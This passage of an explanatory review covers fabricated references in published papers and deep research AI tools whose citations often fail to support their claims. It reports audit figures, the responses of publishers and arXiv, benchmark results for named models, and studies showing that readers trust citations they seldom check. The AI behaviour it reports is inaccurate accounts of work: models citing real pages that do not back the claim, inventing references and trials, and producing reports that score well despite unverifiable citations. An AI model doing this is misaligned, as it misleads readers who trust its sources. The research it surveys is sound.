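Denny and colleagues started with 113,588 references in papers published since 2021. Software picked out 239 suspicious ones whose titles it could not match, and human coders picked out another 225 with doubtful author lists. The researchers then searched for all 464 by hand and found 30 that were fabricated, all in 14 papers published in 2025 or early 2026. At the field's main American conference, the number of fabricated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

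Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, audited 17,842 papers from three language processing conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP). They flagged references that mentioned these venues or arXiv but whose titles matched nothing in their databases, then checked the flagged papers by hand. They confirmed fabricated references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025.

Both audits show that automated flags are unreliable without a human check. Only 295 of the 2,950 papers that Sakai and colleagues flagged contained a confirmed fabrication. The share was about 5% among papers with a single flagged reference, but all ten papers with nine or more flagged references contained one. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors did not match the publisher's records. In 229 cases, the reference was correct in the paper itself and the publisher's data were wrong.

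The largest biomedical audit, led by Maxim Topaz and published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, covered about 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central. It found 4,046 fabricated references among the 97.1 million it could verify, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

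| Audit | Papers | Share with a fabricated or untraceable reference |
|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | Three language-processing conferences | 0.28% in 2024, 2.59% in 2025 |
| Bienz and colleagues | Four high-performance computing conferences | None in 2021, 3.7% in 2025 |
| Denny and colleagues | Main American computing education conference | 2.3% in 2026 |
| Naddaf and Quill | About 4,000 publications in all subjects | At least 1.6% in 2025 |
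| Topaz and colleagues | 2.5 million biomedical papers | 0.04% in 2023, 0.36% in early 2026 |

These are shares of papers, so they are higher than the shares of references that are fabricated. The papers in Sakai and colleagues' audit cite about 42 works each, so if every affected paper from 2025 had one fabricated reference, 2.59% of papers would be affected but only 0.06% of references would be fabricated. Naddaf and Quill's figure is a minimum because they checked only the 100 most suspicious publications, of which 65 had an invalid reference. They used it to estimate that more than 110,000 publications from 2025 are affected.

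Topaz's team and Zhao's team both studied PubMed Central but got very different results. Topaz's team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in late 2025, or about 0.013% of references, compared with Zhao and colleagues' 0.27% in August. The main reason is probably that Topaz's team checked only references with a PubMed identifier, which wholly invented works usually lack. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, also complained to Retraction Watch that Topaz's team had given too little detail about how it used AI to identify fabrications. Data School's *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (2026) describes a more cautious design, in which a language model could clear a suspicious reference but never label one fake.

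### How a nonexistent work gets a record

Google Scholar, where people often check references, can list works that do not exist. Tay explains that when Google Scholar cannot match a reference to a document, it creates a stub record from the bibliography that contained the reference. One paper with a fabricated reference can thus put the invented title into the search results, where another author may find and copy it. Each new citation makes the work look more established. Williamson (2026), in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, used Google Scholar to follow the spread of a reference to an article he had never written.

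Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries, which also affect their own count because they accepted a title as real if several papers had cited it. They would have missed a fabricated reference that many authors copied. Ojala recommends searching Google Scholar for the exact title but warns that this isn't foolproof, particularly if the author found the reference there. Opening the journal issue that should contain the article, as Waite did, is slower but avoids this problem.

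### What repositories, conferences and publishers do

ArXiv has the best-known penalty. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced on X that authors would face a one-year ban if a submission contained "incontrovertible evidence", such as fabricated references, that they had not checked a language model's output. After the ban, authors must get new papers accepted by a peer-reviewed venue before posting them on arXiv. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a somewhat softer practice to CERN Courier (2026). He said arXiv imposes the peer-review requirement in some cases and typically lifts it after three accepted papers. It normally holds all co-authors responsible, but would not suspend an entire collaboration of thousands.

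Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). ArXiv uses a detection algorithm and takes complaints from readers, but its volunteer moderators are overloaded. Gault (2026) reports that by October 2026 submissions had doubled in two years and arXiv had begun to limit how many papers each author could submit. ArXiv still received 42,000 new papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

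Conferences and publishers are starting to check papers' references before review. For ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference, the company GPTZero checked more than 700,000 references and flagged 9,000 for people to examine. The organizers told Naddaf and Quill that about 1,000 manuscripts had flagged references and that they rejected every paper in which they confirmed a fabrication. IOP Publishing screens submissions to all the journals it owns. Springer Nature withdraws submissions with fabricated references, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may allow a revision if the errors do not affect the conclusions. But Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal for Taylor & Francis, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references, and she does not let the authors resubmit those papers.

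There is less agreement about what to do with papers already in print. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argue in *The Lancet* that a journal should retract any paper with a fabricated reference, because its authors are responsible for everything in it. Topaz told Retraction Watch that a correction may be more proportionate when a paper has one or two fabricated references that are incidental to its findings. In his audit, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references.

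Topaz's position suits a paper whose evidence is its own experiment, but is harder to apply to a literature review, whose evidence is the works it cites. His team found that the rate of fabrication was 57% higher in reviews than in other papers. When the team checked in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers.

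## Deep research tools: real sources that may not support the claim

Deep research tools run many searches, read the results and write a long report with citations. OpenAI released one in February 2025, and Google, Perplexity and Microsoft offer others. Publishers now run reference checks that can catch fabricated references but not citations that don't support the claim, which are the more common fault in these tools.

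### From a question to a cited report

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, describe the basic procedure:

1. The model turns the user's question into search queries. For each query, a search engine returns a list of titles, web addresses and short snippets.
2. The model picks pages from the list, and a program fetches their text.
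3. The model repeats these steps, often taking notes, until it stops searching.
4. It writes the report from what it has collected and attaches citations to its claims.

Retrieval makes fabricated references rarer because the model can copy the titles and addresses of real pages. But the model still writes its own sentences, and the pages it cites may not support them.

Yu and colleagues list several ways a deep research tool can end up citing a real source that doesn't support its claim. The model may rely on a snippet without opening the page, or the website may block the program that tries to fetch the page. When sources conflict, the model may follow whichever it found first. If the report needs a detail that none of the pages supplied, the model may fill it in from memory.

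### Working links, unsupported claims

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured how often the cited pages support the claims. The team, from the consulting firm PwC, gave 14 models a web search tool and research questions from two existing benchmarks. A program split each report into sentences, paired each sentence with its citation and fetched the cited page. Every pair then went through three checks:

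- **Link:** whether the address opens.
- **Relevance:** whether the page is about the same topic as the sentence.
- **Support:** whether the page backs the specific facts, numbers and dates in the sentence.

A language model did the second and third checks. The table gives the results for seven of the 11 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

| Model | Link works | Page relevant | Claim supported |
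|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For all 11 models, over 94% of the links worked and over 80% led to relevant pages, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. A reader who clicks on a citation will usually find a real, relevant page, and may conclude that the claim is sound. Newer and larger models were not reliably better. Opus 4.6 did much worse than Opus 4.5, and the small Haiku 4.5 beat every model from OpenAI and Google. The other three models, all open-source, produced a cited report for at most 40% of the questions.

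Onweller and colleagues report 130 questions, but the actual sample may be smaller. Some of their success rates, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, are impossible with 130 questions, and all of the rates fit 30 questions per model.

The team also varied how many times two of the models could call their tools while researching a report.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6, claims supported |
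|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Opus 4.6, while nearly all links still worked and nearly all pages were still relevant. Onweller and colleagues blame information overload, because a model with more sources to combine more often attributes a fact to the wrong source. Another possibility is that longer research leads to more specific claims, which are harder to support.

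The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. Most of the drop in GPT-5.4's support rate came between 2 and 10 tool calls and between 100 and 150, and the paper gives no margins of error. In the main test, the leading models made 73 to 211 tool calls. If that means calls per report, GPT-5.4's 48% support rate in that test is hard to reconcile with its 17% at 150 calls.

More text can sometimes help. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) tested a small model that runs on a laptop by having it write 63 reports on machine learning. When the model saw 1,500 characters of each source it had found, rather than 400, the share of supported claims rose from 45% to 58%. The share was also 58% when the model was given 1,500 characters of each paper that human authors had cited on the same topics. Seeing too little of each source may therefore be a bigger problem than the total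 amount of text, though a larger model could behave differently.

### How strict the support check is

Onweller and colleagues' judge failed a claim if the page contradicted it, if the fact was absent, or if the judge was uncertain. The researchers don't report how many claims failed for each reason, so GPT-5 Mini's score of 39% does not mean that 61% of its claims were false. The judge in *CompareDR* (2026), another test of deep research reports, has separate labels for partial support, contradiction and insufficient material. Under its instructions, failing to obtain a page does not count as contradiction.

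The check also assumes that a citation covers all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. Suppose two sentences explain how common hearing loss is, and a third reports that coffee drinkers have less of it and cites a study. The judge compares all three with the study and may fail the first two, even if the writer meant the citation only for the third. A model that cites once per paragraph will lose more points this way than one that cites every sentence, so part of the gap between models may come from citation style.

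The judge can make mistakes too. The team calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but did not publish how often the reviewers agreed with it.

### Where the errors arise

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces errors through three open-source deep research systems. In each system, several models (or several copies of one) divide the work. A "searcher" condenses web pages, a "researcher" turns the results into notes, and an "orchestrator" assembles the final report. To find where an error first appeared, the team compared sentences from each stage with the material that stage had received.

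In Nvidia's system, AI-Q, 3.8% of the snippets taken from single pages failed, compared with 62% of the sentences in summaries of several pages. The two figures come from different tests. A snippet failed only if cutting it out of the page had removed necessary context, while a summary sentence could also fail because of a missing citation. But in a second system, MS-Agent, only 0.9% of the sentences in summaries of single pages failed the full test. This suggests that most failures occur when a model combines sources, although the two systems also use different models.

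Errors in an early stage don't always reach the reader. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator. About 31% of all final errors were invented content. Most of the others were missing or incomplete citations for claims that the orchestrator's material supported. Such claims may well be true, but the reader can't confirm them from the citations. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the system's own internal notes, which are no use to a reader.

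The third system, TrajectoryKit, runs on a smaller model, and its failures were mostly invented content. It often cited a source for a precise statistic that the source did not contain. Its sources supported only 7% of the claims that needed a citation, yet its reports scored nearly as high as MS-Agent's for overall quality. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a report can score well even when readers cannot verify its individual citations.

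Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple fixes on AI-Q, each on 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator the original snippets instead of the researcher's notes. The other told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. Each raised the share of supported claims from 64.5% to nearly 70% without lowering the quality score. But each figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 percentage points, so the 5-point gain could be due to chance. Using the snippets also raised citation precision, roughly the share of citations that support their claims, from 87.6% to 94.1%, which is somewhat firmer evidence of an improvement.

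These results also depend on a model's judgments, which matched those of human annotators on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.

### Other measurements

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, put 303 questions to public search and research tools in August 2025. For every statement in an answer, they recorded which of the listed sources it cited and which of them supported it. This gave two measures:

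Citation accuracy = citations whose source supports the statement ÷ all citations

Unsupported statements = relevant statements that no listed source supports ÷ all relevant statements

| Deep research tool | Citation accuracy | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini | 50.3% | 53.6% |

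Perplexity's results show why both measures matter. More than half of its citations were accurate, but it gave only about one citation for every five statements, and its sources supported almost none of its relevant statements. GPT-5's citations were far more accurate in deep research mode than in ordinary web search, where accuracy was 31.4%. More thorough research can produce better citations, even though support fell as the number of tool calls rose in Onweller and colleagues' test.

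The DeepTRACE figures should be read with some caution. The paper gives Gemini's accuracy as 50.3% in its table but 40.3% in its text. GPT-5 scored 87.5% on three different measures, an odd coincidence for averages over so many questions. The judge's decisions also correlated only moderately (0.62) with those of human annotators.

*Verified Misguidance* (2026), a larger study, tested ten models with web search on 11,200 real questions from 28 communities. Of 761,495 citations, 30.6% distorted their source. The study covered search-based answers in general, not only deep research reports, but its result is in the same range as the others.

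The newest models in these tests include GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their developers have since released stronger models, whose citations may support their claims better.

### What scientists and librarians make of the tools

In early 2025, Ong, Merle and colleagues asked four tools to write a review article on the researchers' own specialty, the study of the eye for signs of disease elsewhere in the body (*Exploring the Dilemma of AI Use in Medical Research and Knowledge Synthesis*, 2025). OpenAI's tool did best. One reviewer called its article a "good first draft" and thought a mid-tier journal would probably accept it. Readers from outside the field struggled to tell it from a human-written review.

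The experts found faults that those readers had missed, including descriptions of clinical trials that never took place and fabricated references, some of them credited to real researchers. Many claims had no citation, especially towards the end of longer articles. In several places the tool had paraphrased earlier reviews instead of using the original studies. Adding a list of relevant papers to the prompt reduced the number of fabricated references.

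A year later, three of these researchers joined Wong, Ong and colleagues in writing *Deep Research Agents* (2026), which concludes that the latest models have "largely solved the problem of blatantly fabricated references", but that smaller errors and unsupported citations remain. Evidence in the article suggests that this is too generous to some tools. In a test it describes, Keplinger and colleagues had five tools write a dermatology review. About 95% of the references from OpenAI's tool could be identified, but about half of those from Gemini and Perplexity had fake authors or titles. Even with OpenAI's tool, more than half of the cited statements contained an inaccuracy or misrepresented the source.

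In *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For*, the librarian Aaron Tay recommends academic services such as Undermind, Elicit and SciSpace over the general tools. Academic services almost never fabricate references, because they can check each one against their own databases of papers. This is a good reason to prefer them for finding papers, but it doesn't show that their citations support the claims any better. Tay considers support an unsolved problem for academic tools too, and estimates that about 80% of citations from the best deep research tools support the claims they're attached to.

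Tay argues that deep research tools are still useful for getting to know an unfamiliar field. Someone learning which papers, groups and disputes matter will go on to read the papers, so a few wrong statements do little harm. Tay's example is a report of 50 claims with an error rate of about 5%, but that rate is for GPT-5's answers in general. The 80% figure for citations would instead leave ten of the 50 claims unsupported.

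The argument works best if the errors are scattered. A newcomer will find it harder to recover from a report that is one-sided throughout. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that deep research tools gave one-sided answers to between 55% and 95% of debate questions.

Weiss, a research consultant, is more enthusiastic in *AI Deep Research and Why the Old School Has Closed* (2026). He argues that the tools can often do days of work in a fraction of the time, and that the researcher's main job has moved from finding information to checking it. He gives no measurements of the time saved, and checking could use up much of it. Wong and colleagues expect most of the savings early in a project, when a tool narrows down what a person has to read.

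Weiss also suggests asking the tool to argue against its own conclusions. He warns against treating agreement between two tools as confirmation, because both may draw on the same sources.

### Paywalls and weak web pages

The tools generally can't read articles behind paywalls. Ong and colleagues point out that this biases the tools' reports towards open-access work, which may not be the best evidence on a question. The paywalls also make the tools unreliable for showing that something does not exist. Weiss notes that "I found no evidence" may only mean that the tool did not search the right database or could not get past a paywall.

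About 15% of the cited pages were paywalled or missing, so Narayanan Venkit and colleagues left them out of the calculations that needed the full text.

Many of the pages that are free to read are weak sources. Weiss cites the marketing company Semrush's analysis of 230,000 prompts, in which Reddit, LinkedIn, Wikipedia, Medium and YouTube together made up around a third of the sources cited. *Verified Misguidance* found that 27.1% of citations were to sources unsuited to the subject. Such a source can match the claim exactly and still be poor evidence for it. Weiss recommends telling the tool to use Reddit and Wikipedia only as leads and to prioritize official statistics and peer-reviewed papers.

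### Whether citations make readers more trusting

In *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), 4,927 US adults rated AI-generated answers to questions such as how often adults need vaccines. The researchers randomly varied whether the answers had reference links and whether those links were valid or instead broken or invented. Links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and it made no difference whether the links were valid.

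*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 303 people asked ChatGPT their own questions. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations, and some participants got random links taken from other people's questions. Random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Five citations did not raise trust more than one did.

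The two experiments had different results on whether bad links reduce trust in an answer. One possible reason is that Ding and colleagues' participants could see the web address by hovering over a citation, and a random address often looks out of place. A deep research tool's unsupported citation usually links to a relevant page, so its address would not look out of place. Neither experiment tested such citations.

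People rarely check the references. Ding and colleagues' participants checked the citations for only 9.8% of the answers that had them. Those who checked reported less trust, but they may have checked because they already doubted the answer. In another user study, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people hovered over or clicked on fewer than 25% of references on every platform. They were mostly satisfied with the answers, even on platforms whose references were less accurate.

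Citations can also protect readers who check them. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes research in which people were less likely to rely on a model's wrong answers when it gave sources they could verify. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports a study by Kim and colleagues in which sources made people more confident in AI answers. Checking the sources helped people judge which answers to rely on, but they still accepted some wrong ones.
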